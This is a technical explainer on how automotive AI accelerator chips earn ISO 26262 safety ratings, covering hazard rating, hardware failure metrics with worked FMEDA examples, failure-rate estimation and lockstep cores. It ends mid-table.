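# Functional safety certification of AI accelerators under ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

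## What does an ASIL rating on a chip mean?

Makers of automotive chips that run neural networks sell them with a safety rating, usually "ASIL B" or "ASIL D". ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Functional safety here means only the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

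These chips contain an AI accelerator, a chip or block within a chip built to run neural networks fast. To find the cars and pedestrians in a camera image, a trained network multiplies and adds numbers billions of times. The accelerator does most of this work in an array of multiply-accumulate units, thousands of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Memory beside the array holds the network's weights (the numbers that training settled on) and the intermediate results, while control logic sends each unit the right data at each clock tick. In a car, the accelerator usually sits inside a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that also holds general processors, memory and interfaces. The general processors prepare the images, interpret the network's output and send requests to the brakes and steering. A fault anywhere along this path can corrupt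 the result.

Automatic emergency braking needs that result to detect obstacles, and lane keeping needs it to find the lane. How much safety depends on the chip varies with the driver's role. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives, under limited conditions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

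### How engineers arrive at a rating

The first edition of ISO 26262, comprising ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011) and its companion parts, covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, of December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles, and a new part on semiconductors. That part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018), is "informative", meaning that it offers chip developers possible interpretations of the other parts but sets no requirements. A third edition is under way, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

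ISO 26262 covers a vehicle system from concept through development, production and operation to decommissioning. Ratings come from the concept phase, which is described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Engineers first define the "item", the vehicle-level system under study, such as the brakes. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, listing the ways the item could malfunction and the situations in which that would hurt someone. From this they derive safety goals, which are top-level requirements for the vehicle, and then a functional safety concept, which assigns the work of meeting those goals to parts of the system. Hardware and software development follow, with a matching test stage for each design stage.

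*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) shows how much work the concept phase can take. The study, done for the US road safety agency NHTSA, checked nine vehicle-level hazards against 201 driving scenarios, which combined speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrian presence. This produced eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements.

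Engineers rate each hazardous event, meaning a malfunction paired with a situation, on three scales. The definitions here combine those in Becker and colleagues with the more concrete ones in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Class | Severity (S): how bad is the harm? | Exposure (E): how often does the situation occur? | Controllability (C): how many people could avoid the harm? |
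|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more | Less than 90% |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

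The standard has a lookup table for the rest, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the class numbers. A total of 10, possible only with S3, E4 and C3, gives ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough and ISO 26262 adds no requirements. A zero on any scale also means no ASIL.

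Why should adding labels make sense? Werling and colleagues write out the underlying risk as a product, which for a hazard that needs a triggering situation is

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of the hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury.

Exposure roughly represents how often the situation occurs, controllability the probability of a collision, and severity the probability of injury. The remaining factor is the probability of the hazardous behaviour itself, and the ASIL indicates how hard engineers must work to keep it small. If each step on a scale changes the probability about tenfold, as a drop from 99% to 90% controllability does by raising the chance of a collision from 1% to 10%, then adding the class numbers is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. This approximation is rough, particularly for severity.

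*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists inadvertent airbag deployment at ASIL D, loss of the brake lights at ASIL B, and loss of the rear lights on both sides at ASIL A.

### Two braking failures

If a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway suddenly brakes with full force for no reason, the resulting crash can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so exposure is E4. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines controllability to include people near the vehicle as well as its driver, and here the driver behind matters most. At 130 km/h a one-second gap is about 36 metres. A driver who takes one second to react uses up the whole gap before starting to brake, and anyone slower or with weaker brakes hits the car in front. It would be hard to argue that nine in ten drivers in dense traffic could avoid that, so controllability is C3. The total is 10,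 which gives ASIL D. Becker and colleagues also rated unintended deceleration at ASIL D.

Now suppose the same car's automatic emergency braking misses the stationary cars at the tail of a traffic jam. The potential crash is just as severe (S3), but the failure does damage only if it coincides with an emergency, which most drivers plausibly meet a few times a year (E2). The driver is still responsible, is watching the road and has a working brake pedal. If 99 in 100 such drivers would stop in time, the controllability class is C1, the total is 6 and the rating is QM. An assessor who trusts only 90 in 100 drivers to stop in time would choose C2, which gives ASIL A.

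| Failure | S | E | C | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking for nothing at 130 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Emergency braking misses an obstacle, driver responsible | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Emergency braking misses an obstacle, nobody watching the road | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Brakes fail when the driver presses the pedal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Failing to brake for a real obstacle therefore gets a far lower rating than braking for nothing, even though it sounds worse. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports the same ordering from a hazard workshop on SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. Participants concluded that the main hazards came from "ghost" braking, because a human driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, whereas sudden unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

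Counting on the driver to cover for failed emergency braking looks circular, because emergency braking exists for when the driver has failed to react. The defence is that a car whose emergency braking has silently failed is no worse than a car that never had it, and society accepts cars without it. This defence is reasonable as long as drivers behave as if the function were absent, but it weakens once they start to rely on it.

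At Level 3 the driver isn't watching the road and can't be relied on to step in, so controllability goes to C3. The rating for the same missed obstacle then rises from QM to ASIL B, with no change to the car's hardware. A traffic-jam system has to brake for the car ahead on practically every drive, so its exposure is E4, and the rating reaches ASIL D if the crash could be fatal.

Assigning these classes takes judgement, and competent people can disagree. Khastgir and colleagues divided twelve practitioners, eight of them functional safety specialists, into three groups and asked each group to rate the same two events for a driverless low-speed pod. For the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, the first-round ratings ranged from ASIL A to ASIL C. After a reshuffle of the groups, two chose ASIL C and the third chose QM. The researchers then gave the groups explicit rules for rating severity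 and controllability. The groups disagreed again, and after another reshuffle they agreed on only one of the two events, which they rated ASIL A. A study of twelve people rating a pod without a steering wheel is thin evidence about ordinary cars, where assessors have years of precedent to go on. But Becker and colleagues also found disagreement over a conventional braking system. For unintended propulsion at high speed in heavy traffic, one analyst rated controllability C2 and another C3, and they never reached consensus.

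The disagreement has practical consequences because developing to a higher ASIL costs more. Khastgir and colleagues note that the industry leans towards lower ratings for this reason.

### Why the rating belongs to a function

The engineers in the braking example rated events on the road, and their ratings did not depend on which chip the car had. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers write a safety goal for every hazardous event that is not QM, and all later safety requirements derive from these goals. The goal "prevent unintended vehicle deceleration", at ASIL D, becomes a requirement on the brake controller, then on whatever can send it a braking request, and eventually on an SoC and the accelerator inside it, so the chip inherits its ASIL from the safety goal.

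An ASIL depends on the item as much as on the hazard. In the NHTSA study, insufficient deceleration is rated ASIL D because the item is the brakes themselves, so the driver can't compensate by pressing the pedal. Losing automatic emergency braking also means insufficient deceleration, but it was rated QM in the example above. Similarly, Becker and colleagues rated unintended sideways motion ASIL B as a braking hazard, assuming the driver can still steer, but cautioned that it may deserve a higher rating as a steering hazard.

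Designers can also choose which components must meet a strict requirement. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver cannot control extreme steering torque even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing it is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limit on steering force meets that requirement without interpreting the camera image. The car may still drift out of its lane within that limit, but the driver can correct a gentle drift, so that failure is usually rated QM. The network that finds the lane could then run on a chip with no ASIL rating. Without an attentive driver, this arrangement fails because a limiter cannot distinguish a wrong steering command from a right one, and the strict requirements then apply to everything that detects the danger and reacts to it.

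A chip has no hazards of its own, so "ASIL B" on its data sheet refers to what ISO's vocabulary calls "ASIL capability", the capability of an element to meet *assumed* safety requirements of a given ASIL. The supplier has shown that the chip could serve a safety goal of that level, provided the goal resembles the one the supplier assumed. Ward (2024), then head of functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, remarked in the talk *Developments in ISO 26262* that people use the term "ASIL" too readily and without proper context.

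### Why a chip carries two ratings

Two kinds of fault can make a chip malfunction. The first is a systematic fault, which is a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. For example, an accelerator's control logic might compute a wrong memory address whenever an image has a particular width. Every copy of the chip would have this fault. Shuler's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* describes systematic faults as "designed into" the system. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the related procedures removes them.

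A random hardware fault occurs unpredictably in a correctly designed part. It may be permanent, such as a worn-out transistor, or transient, such as a memory bit flipped by a particle from a cosmic-ray shower. The bit flip affects one chip in one car, and there may be no trace of it after a restart.

Design errors and random hardware faults need almost entirely different remedies. Careful design reviews cannot stop a cosmic ray from flipping a bit. Running a calculation on two identical circuits and comparing the answers will catch a flipped bit in one of them, but not a design error that makes both give the same wrong answer. ISO 26262 therefore has separate requirements for each kind of fault.

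ISO 26262 addresses systematic faults by prescribing a way of working that gets stricter at each level. In the 2011 edition, for example, it recommends tests with deliberately injected faults for software units at ASIL A to C and highly recommends them at D. Engineers do not calculate a failure rate for systematic faults. For software, Werling and colleagues explain that there is no broadly accepted method of measuring reliability statistically, so the standards rely on methods that have worked in past projects. The standard does set numerical targets for random faults, because engineers can estimate the rates of physical failures. The chip's safety mechanisms, the features that detect or control faults, must deal with a large enough share of them. At ASIL D, for instance, they must deal with at least 99% of the faults that could directly violate a safety goal.

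A chip can therefore have different ratings for its development process and for random faults, and suppliers often state the two separately, for example ASIL D for the process and ASIL B for random faults. The process rating tends to be the higher one because a stricter process takes engineering time only once, while duplicated circuits and error-correcting memory take up silicon on every chip sold, and an accelerator's arithmetic units already fill a large area. When a supplier quotes a single letter, it helps to ask which rating it refers to. The letter may cover only the development process, because ISO's definition of ASIL capability includes the random-fault targets only "if needed".

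### Rating a chip without a car

ASIL ratings are derived from the vehicle, but a chip designer usually has no particular vehicle to work from. The design of an SoC starts years before the cars that will use it, and the supplier hopes to sell it to several carmakers for several functions. A chip also does not count as a "system" under ISO 26262, which, as Shuler points out, requires a system to have at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator.

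A supplier that sells chips on the open market has no real safety goal to start from, so to follow ISO 26262 it must develop the chip as a safety element out of context (SEooC). This is a part developed to the standard without a specific vehicle in mind, on stated assumptions about its use. The supplier assumes a plausible use, such as a camera-based braking function with an ASIL B safety goal, derives the requirements that function would place on the chip, and develops the chip to meet them. A carmaker that commissions a chip for one known vehicle could in principle skip this step.

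The safety manual lists the supplier's assumptions of use, the conditions a customer must meet for the rating to hold. Some concern the function and its ASIL. Others assign part of the safety work to the customer. Shuler mentions clock and voltage monitors, which often sit outside the block a supplier delivers, so the customer has to add them. He was an executive at Arteris, which sells the on-chip networks that link the blocks of an SoC, and he also cites its practice. Arteris delivers a design, not silicon, so the chip maker chooses the manufacturing process and takes on all requirements that concern it. The supplier and customer record who is responsible for what in a development interface agreement.

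Arteris' *Navigating ISO 26262 Part 11* (2026) similarly says that suppliers of finished chips should tell customers the intended operating conditions, available diagnostics and limitations. Arteris has a commercial interest in making compliance look manageable, but the paper says plainly that a third-party certificate can help the customer's analysis but does not replace it. The customer must still compare each assumption with the actual vehicle.

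The comparison can fail if, for example, a carmaker takes the chip developed for the ASIL B braking function, in a car whose driver is responsible, and wants to use it in a Level 3 traffic-jam system. The chip and its certificate are the same, but the safety goal may now be ASIL D, in which case the assumption behind the rating no longer holds. The carmaker then has to add protection elsewhere in the system, have the supplier rework the chip and its analysis, or buy a different chip.

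## How are the hardware failure targets calculated?

Engineers estimate how often each part of a chip will fail at random and how many of those failures the safety mechanisms would miss. They then compare the rate of missed failures with targets that depend on the ASIL.

Hardware failure targets are measured in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion operating hours, so a 1,000 FIT chip fails on average once in a million hours, which is longer than any car runs. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, an *In Compliance* magazine article, takes 9,500 hours as a typical useful life. Over that time a 1,000 FIT chip has slightly less than a 1% chance of failing, which means about 9,500 failures in a fleet of a million cars.

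The calculation starts from the base failure rate, which is how often the part fails under normal conditions, before accounting for any safety mechanisms. Rajaram's Texas Instruments white paper, *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380*, describes how this rate changes over a chip's life. Manufacturing defects cause a burst of early failures, which factory screening reduces. The rate then stays flat for a long period and rises again as the transistors and wiring wear out. ISO 26262 has no method for a rate that changes over time, so engineers assume a pessimistic constant rate for the whole life.

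Permanent and transient faults have separate base rates. Bits flipped by radiation count towards the transient rate. Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt data, but Rajaram leaves it out, classing it as a systematic fault because good design practice can manage it.

### The three hardware measures

How much a fault matters depends on whether it can violate a safety goal and whether a safety mechanism would catch it. Some faults are safe, such as a bit flip in a memory cell that the chip overwrites before reading. A single-point fault occurs in a part with no safety mechanism and directly violates a safety goal. A residual fault does the same in a part whose safety mechanism misses it.

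A latent fault does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed. For example, if the circuit that corrects memory errors fails without being detected, the neural network keeps working normally until a bit flips in that memory and the error goes uncorrected.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the safety-related failure rate that is neither single-point nor residual. In the form that *ACCESS* (2024) gives, with the symbols written out, it is

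SPFM = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total safety-related rate.

The total includes the safe faults of safety-related parts. The latent fault metric (LFM) applies the same idea to what is left after removing the single-point and residual faults:

LFM = 1 − latent rate / (total safety-related rate − single-point rate − residual rate).

The single-point fault metric and the latent-fault metric are percentages, while the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate, in FIT, at which random hardware faults violate the safety goal over the operating life.

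The In Compliance article uses an electric power steering system as its example. The chip that drives the steering motor can fail by passing too much current, at an estimated 28 FIT, which turns the wheel without a command. A software check looks for implausible current and opens a relay to cut the power. The article puts the check's diagnostic coverage, the share of the failure rate that it catches, at 90%. The 2.8 FIT it misses count directly toward the PMHF. The other 25.2 FIT cause harm only if part of the safety mechanism, such as the relay, has already failed, and the car tests the relay at every start. In the full calculation, 99.98% of the probability of this failure comes from the faults that the check misses. Adding up the single-point and residual rates therefore gives a good but slightly low first estimate of the PMHF.

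The targets in Rajaram's white paper are these:

| ASIL | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT |

If a million cars each ran for 9,500 hours, random faults would violate the safety goal in about 95 of them at 10 FIT and about 950 at 100 FIT. A violation leads to an accident only in some driving situations.

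The standard is less strict about these numbers than data sheets suggest. *AURIX MCU*, a support article from the German chip maker Infineon, reproduces the standard's tables, whose titles call each one a "possible source for derivation" of the target. Developers may justify targets in other ways, such as by comparison with a similar, well-trusted design. They may also replace the PMHF with a second method, which evaluates each cause of a safety goal violation separately. According to In Compliance, the first edition required the PMHF for ASIL C and D but only recommended it for ASIL B.

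Infineon also gives the PMHF limits as strict inequalities, so a result of exactly 10 FIT does not meet the ASIL D limit. All these figures come from the 2018 edition, which remains the published version while ISO ballots the draft of the third edition.

### How much of the budget a chip may use

The PMHF target covers all random faults that can violate one safety goal. For automatic emergency braking, the camera, the SoC, its power supply and the brake controller share a single budget of 100 FIT or 10 FIT. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) gives an example of dividing such a budget between two systems.

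The share for one chip varies widely. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives an example in which a complete electronic control unit gets 3 FIT, leaving the rest for other hardware. *Making Autonomous Cars Safer One Chip at a Time*, a conference tutorial, divides an item's 10 FIT into portions below 1 FIT and then below 0.1 FIT for individual elements. Analog Devices' *Know Your Safety Application Notes* (2025) suggests that a single chip might get 1% of a safety function's budget under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based.

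A chip supplier therefore cannot calculate a final PMHF. In 90insu's support thread *PMHF Value (in FIT)* (2026), a customer asked the chip maker NXP for the PMHF of several microcontrollers. An NXP representative replied that it could not give one, because PMHF depends on the system's layout and use, which NXP does not know. NXP supplies the residual and latent failure rates, and customers use them in their own calculations.

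### A worked example

Engineers calculate the three measures in a table called an FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis). They divide the chip into blocks and list the ways each block can fail. They then assign each failure mode a failure rate, a safety mechanism and a diagnostic coverage. An FMEDA covers only random hardware faults.

The example below uses invented numbers and one row per block. For simplicity, it has no safe faults, and every fault the mechanisms miss violates the safety goal. An FMEDA for a real accelerator would be far longer. According to the 2018 paper on control design, hardware for automated vehicles is so complex that many of the standard's detailed analysis techniques become very burdensome or even impossible.

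| Block | Failure rate (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage | Missed (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 800 | 99% | 8 |
| Compute array | 150 | 60% | 60 |
| Control logic and interconnect | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Whole chip | 1,000 | | 73 |

The coverage values match three classes in NXP's FMEDA tool: 60% for low, 90% for medium and 99% for high. A vendor has to support such figures with evidence, typically from injecting faults into a simulation of the chip.

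The SPFM is 1 − 73/1,000 = 92.7%, enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. The compute array has only 15% of the failures but accounts for 60 of the 73 FIT that the mechanisms miss. To reach ASIL C, the mechanisms could miss at most 30 FIT. Memory and control logic already account for 13 of these, so coverage of the array would have to rise from 60% to about 89%.

Now suppose that 100 of the remaining 927 FIT are latent. The LFM is 1 − 100/927 = 89.2%, enough for ASIL C and just short of ASIL D.

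The 73 FIT count in full toward the PMHF. A calculation posted in the NXP thread estimates the contribution of double faults as the latent rate times the detected rate times the lifetime, which here is 100 FIT × 827 FIT × 10,000 hours, or about 0.8 FIT. The chip therefore uses about 74 of the 100 FIT that ASIL B allows for the whole safety goal, leaving 26 FIT for everything else in the braking function. A carmaker could reasonably refuse the chip for that reason, even though its SPFM and LFM meet the ASIL B targets.

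Raising the coverage to 99% in every block cuts the missed faults to 8 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10 FIT. The SPFM is then exactly 99%, which meets the ASIL D target. But this one chip uses the whole ASIL D budget of 10 FIT, and double faults add almost 1 FIT more. With the same 100 FIT latent, the LFM is 1 − 100/990 = 89.9%, so the chip narrowly misses that target as well. Cutting its missed faults to 1 FIT, a more realistic share of the budget, would require 99.9% coverage in every block or a base failure rate of 100 FIT instead of 1,000.

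### Why a good percentage can hide a high failure rate

The NXP thread has a real case of this conflict, although the chips are microcontrollers and the figures come from an informal calculation. In its 172-pin package, the S32K324 has about 3,985 FIT of safety-related failures, of which 3.5 FIT remain after the safety mechanisms. In its 257-pin package, the total is almost the same, at 3,978 FIT, but 10.4 FIT remain. The SPFM is 99.9% for the smaller package and 99.7% for the larger, so both meet the 99% target. But in the larger package, the chip by itself exceeds the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows for the whole safety goal.

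Adding well-protected memory can raise the SPFM while the number of dangerous faults grows. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues analysed a small memory buffer with error correction. Enlarging it from 16 entries to 1,024 raised its SPFM from 90.60% to 97.17%, past the ASIL C target. The SPFM rose because the protected memory grew faster than the unprotected control logic, which itself went from 658 possible faults to 17,466. AI accelerators contain a great deal of memory, and error correction protects memory with little overhead, so the same effect can give a chip a high SPFM even when its compute array has weak protection.

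### Where the base failure rate comes from

New chips have no field record, so manufacturers either test a sample or take a figure from a handbook.

In a life test, the manufacturer runs a sample of chips at high temperature to speed up failures, typically for 1,000 hours at 125°C. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* counts one hour at 125°C as 77 hours at 55°C. If 1,000 chips all survive the test, they have accumulated the equivalent of 77 million hours at 55°C. The true failure rate is still not zero, so engineers quote an upper bound, which here is about 12 FIT at 60% confidence and 30 FIT at 90%. If the manufacturer tested only 100 equally reliable chips and none failed, the 60% bound would be 120 FIT. Analog Devices warns that small samples give artificially high rates.

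NXP reports life-test results below 2 FIT for two small microcontrollers, at 60% confidence and a chip temperature of 70°C. The support thread gives thousands of FIT. The S32K324 is a different chip, but the gap probably has more to do with which failures the tests count. According to Rajaram, life tests capture failures in the silicon but not those that arise between the silicon and its package. They also aren't designed to measure bit flips from radiation, which presumably make up most of the larger totals.

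The two common handbooks for estimating failure rates are SN 29500, from Siemens, and IEC TR 62380, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. An engineer using SN 29500 looks up a reference rate for the type of chip and its transistor count, then adjusts it for temperature and voltage. The reference rates come largely from parts that customers returned. IEC TR 62380 adds together separate rates for the silicon, the package and electrical overstress. It dates from 2004 and IEC has since replaced it, but ISO kept its model in the semiconductor part of ISO 26262.

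The silicon formula, which NXP reproduces, lowers the failure rate per transistor by about 30% for each later year of manufacture. Over twenty years, the rate falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value. For a current accelerator with billions of transistors, the handbook relies on a trend extrapolated from chips made two decades ago.

Analog Devices describes the SN 29500 handbook as conservative, while Rajaram calls it inherently optimistic. It looks conservative beside a laboratory life test because its data include returned parts that customers damaged electrically, which never happens in such a test. It looks optimistic because it leaves out failures of the solder joints between chip and circuit board, which IEC TR 62380 includes. ISO 26262 makes those joints the responsibility of whoever builds the chip into a system, so a supplier may leave them out. A customer who assumes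 that the supplier included them will undercount failures.

### How driving conditions change the rate

Both handbooks need a mission profile, a description of how long the chip runs, how hot it gets and how often it warms up and cools down. Tatman (2020), in *IEC TR 62380 FIT Rate Scaling for different mission profile*, calculated the effect of the profile for one small Texas Instruments chip. In the engine-control profile, the chip spends part of its time at 100°C and part at 75°C. In the passenger-compartment profile, it spends most of its running time at about 45°C. In this model, an hour at 100°C causes about eight times as many silicon failures as an hour at 47°C. Switching from the engine-control profile to the passenger-compartment profile cuts the chip's estimated failure rate from 5.4 to about 2.6 FIT.

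Tatman's chip uses 90 milliwatts, which warms it by 15°C. An AI accelerator can draw hundreds of times as much power, so its temperature depends heavily on the carmaker's cooling, and a profile that assumes good cooling may not match conditions in the actual car.

The profile also assumes that the car is parked most of the time. In both of Tatman's cases, the chip runs for about 6% of the year, roughly 500 hours, and the formula spreads the failures over all the hours in the year. The same silicon failures would give a rate about 17 times as high per hour of driving. A robotaxi that drives most of the day would also have far more running hours in which its chip could fail. Rajaram advises stating the usage profile with the rate and checking what kind of hour the rate refers to.

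A different profile can change the PMHF a lot while barely changing the SPFM. If every block's failure rate halves, the hypothetical chip's undetected failure rate falls from 73 FIT to 36.5 FIT, but its SPFM stays at 92.7%.

The same is true of neutron flux, the density of neutrons from cosmic rays, which drives part of the transient rate. An FMEDA tool from Texas Instruments defaults to the flux at sea level in New York City. In Denver, at 1,600 metres, the flux is roughly three to four times as high. If neutrons caused all the invented chip's faults, tripling the flux would raise the missed faults from 73 FIT to 219 FIT, more than twice the ASIL B budget. The SPFM would again stay at 92.7%.

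### How accounting choices change the percentage

The assumed share of safe faults does change the SPFM. The Texas Instruments tool treats all permanent faults as dangerous by default but assumes that 50% of transient faults in memory and digital logic are safe. If all faults in the invented chip are transient, this default cuts the missed faults from 73 to 36.5 FIT, while the total stays at 1,000 FIT. The SPFM rises from 92.7% to 96.35% with no change to the chip. A design at 85%, which fails ASIL B, would rise to 92.5% and pass.

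Many transient faults are harmless, so assuming that none are would be too pessimistic. But 50% is a round default, and the true share depends on the chip and the program it runs. A detailed analysis can replace such guesses. Grosse and colleagues first made cautious estimates for their 16-entry buffer and got an SPFM of 85.35%. They then traced how each fault would spread through the circuit and found that only about half the faults in one part of the error-correction logic could violate the safety goal, and that this part also caught some of its own faults. Using these findings, they calculated the 90.60% SPFM reported above for the same hardware, which passes the ASIL B threshold.

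Where engineers count the benefit of error correction matters even more. *Enabling Cross-Layer Reliability and Functional Safety Assessment Through ML-Based Compact Models* (2021) estimates the failure rate of a memory with error correction from multi-bit flips alone, because the circuit repairs single ones. This is a sensible way to estimate how often the memory will actually fail, but Rajaram points out that under ISO 26262, error correction should count toward coverage and must not reduce the base failure rate. If engineers reduced the invented memory's base rate from 800 FIT to 8 FIT, the chip's total would fall to 208 FIT. The chip would still miss the same 73 FIT, so its SPFM would drop to 64.9%, far below the ASIL B target.

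The inputs are estimates even when everyone follows the same rules. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics*, Armato, Kehl and Fischer of Bosch (2026) note that coverage and the split between failure modes often rest on expert judgement, and they propose attaching an error margin to the SPFM. For each row of the FMEDA, they multiply the failure rate by the uncertainty in its coverage, and the uncertainty in the failure rate by the share of faults that the mechanisms miss. They then take the square root of the sum of the squares of all these products. In their example, part of a processor core, the SPFM was uncertain by 0.53 percentage points, which they say could be enough to turn a pass at ASIL B into a fail.

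The same method applied to the invented chip gives a larger margin of error. Suppose the array's coverage is uncertain by 10 percentage points, the memory's by 1 and the control logic's by 5. These correspond to uncertainties of 15 FIT, 8 FIT and 2.5 FIT, which combine to about 17 FIT. The SPFM becomes 92.7% give or take 1.7 points. The low end of that range, 91%, still clears the 90% target, but only by one point. The array accounts for about three quarters of the variance, so more tests there would reduce the uncertainty most.

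The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Armato and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, for example when one safety mechanism covers several failure modes. Overestimating its coverage then affects all of them in the same direction, so the true margin is wider than calculated.

### Can customers compare vendors' figures?

According to Rajaram, customers can compare the base failure rates of similar chips from two manufacturers if both use the same assumptions, or at least state them. Vendors are more likely to state their assumptions than to use the same ones, so the customer would still have to convert one vendor's figures to the other's assumptions. In an invented example, two vendors selling identical chips could publish SPFMs of 92.7% and 96.35% just by treating safe faults differently.

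Vendors also differ in the kind of failure rate they give. The 2021 paper on compact models describes three options. A worst-case rate is guaranteed not to be too low, but it may lead customers to add protection they don't need. A rate for a recommended use is lower but holds only for that use. A formula lets customers calculate the rate for their actual design.

A spreadsheet the customer can adjust comes closest to the formula. In the Texas Instruments version, the user marks which blocks and pins are safety-related and selects the diagnostics, which changes the three measures. NXP also adapts its FMEDAs on request. In the support thread *S32K312 FMEDA*, an NXP representative asked a customer for the mission profile, the package, the failure-rate handbook and the list of safety-related peripherals. A customer comparing two accelerators can give both vendors the same information, along with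 a common neutron flux and share of safe faults, and then compare the missed FIT as well as the SPFM.

That removes differences in assumptions but not errors in judgement, such as overestimating coverage. The In Compliance article describes such an analysis as "merely a structured record of the analyst's best understanding". A difference of a fraction of a percentage point in SPFM is weak evidence that one chip is safer than another. A tenfold difference in missed FIT under the same assumptions is much harder to attribute to errors in judgement.

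## How do lockstep cores and safety islands work?

The established way for a processor core to meet the 99% target of ASIL D is lockstep, which means building the core twice and comparing the two copies as they run. Arm, which licenses processor designs to chip makers, notes that lockstep has worked for years in microcontrollers, the small, simple processors that control systems such as brakes. Chips that run neural networks also use lockstep, but mostly in a small supervising section called a safety island.

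### What happens when two cores disagree

The main core and the checker core receive the same instructions and data, but only the main core's results go out to the rest of the chip. Most designs run the checker core a fixed few clock cycles behind, often two, by delaying its inputs. They delay a copy of the main core's outputs by the same amount so that the two cores' results can be compared. A brief dip in the supply voltage then hits the cores at different points in the program, so it will probably corrupt different results. Without the delay, both cores could make the same error and the comparison would miss it.

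A comparator checks the cores' outputs on every clock cycle and raises an error signal if they differ. The system's developer decides how the system responds. Arm's examples are rebooting, or checking again after a set time to see whether the error is still there. In the microcontrollers covered by Microchip's *Dual Core Lockstep*, the comparator sits outside the main processor, and a mismatch resets the chip directly.

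A lockstep pair can detect a fault but not correct it, because the comparator cannot identify which core is wrong. Correction would take a third core and a majority vote.

The comparator can also stop working. This would have no effect until a core failed too, so it is a latent fault, and designers add a way to test the comparator. On Microchip's chips, software sets a control bit that feeds the comparator a false error. Antmicro's *Dual core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes a similar test on an open-source processor, in which software on the main core injects errors into the lockstep block.

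### What lockstep misses

Lockstep detects almost any random hardware fault in either core once the fault changes an output, but it misses anything that affects both cores in the same way.

Lockstep does not detect design bugs, software bugs, or the mistakes of a trained network, such as taking a pedestrian for a signpost. The staggered start helps against a brief disturbance of the shared clock or power supply, but a voltage that stays too low can cause the same error in both cores. Chips therefore have separate voltage and clock monitors.

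Lockstep also misses corrupted input. A typical lockstep pair duplicates the processing logic but shares one memory, because a second copy of the memory would take up a lot of silicon. If a word in that memory is wrong and error correction doesn't detect it, both cores read the same wrong word and their outputs still match.

### Split-lock and hybrid modes

Lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one, and it is hard to apply to fast, complex processors, which Arm describes as less deterministic. The cycle on which a result appears can vary on these processors, and a comparator would treat a harmless timing difference as a fault.

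One alternative is to run two copies of the program on separate cores and have a safety island compare their outputs. This lets developers protect only the programs that need it. But the island compares results only when they are ready, rather than on every cycle, and Arm warns that the approach makes the system far more complex.

Arm also offers split-lock, which it introduced on its Cortex-A76AE processor. The same pair of cores can run locked together or as two independent cores. According to the trade publication EEJournal, the choice takes effect only at reset, and the checking hardware is on the chip even in split mode.

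A newer option is hybrid mode, which Arm offers on the Cortex-R82AE, a processor for real-time control. According to Arm's *Functional Safety compute for the Software-defined Vehicle*, hybrid mode keeps the logic that a group of cores shares in lockstep while the cores themselves run independently. The cores rely on software test libraries, which are programs that run known calculations and check the answers. These tests find a broken transistor but may miss a bit that flips between tests. Arm sells optional circuitry to detect such transient faults.

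For a group of four cores, the trade-off looks like this:

| Mode | What runs in lockstep | Useful work | Random-fault capability of the R82AE |
|---|---|---|---|
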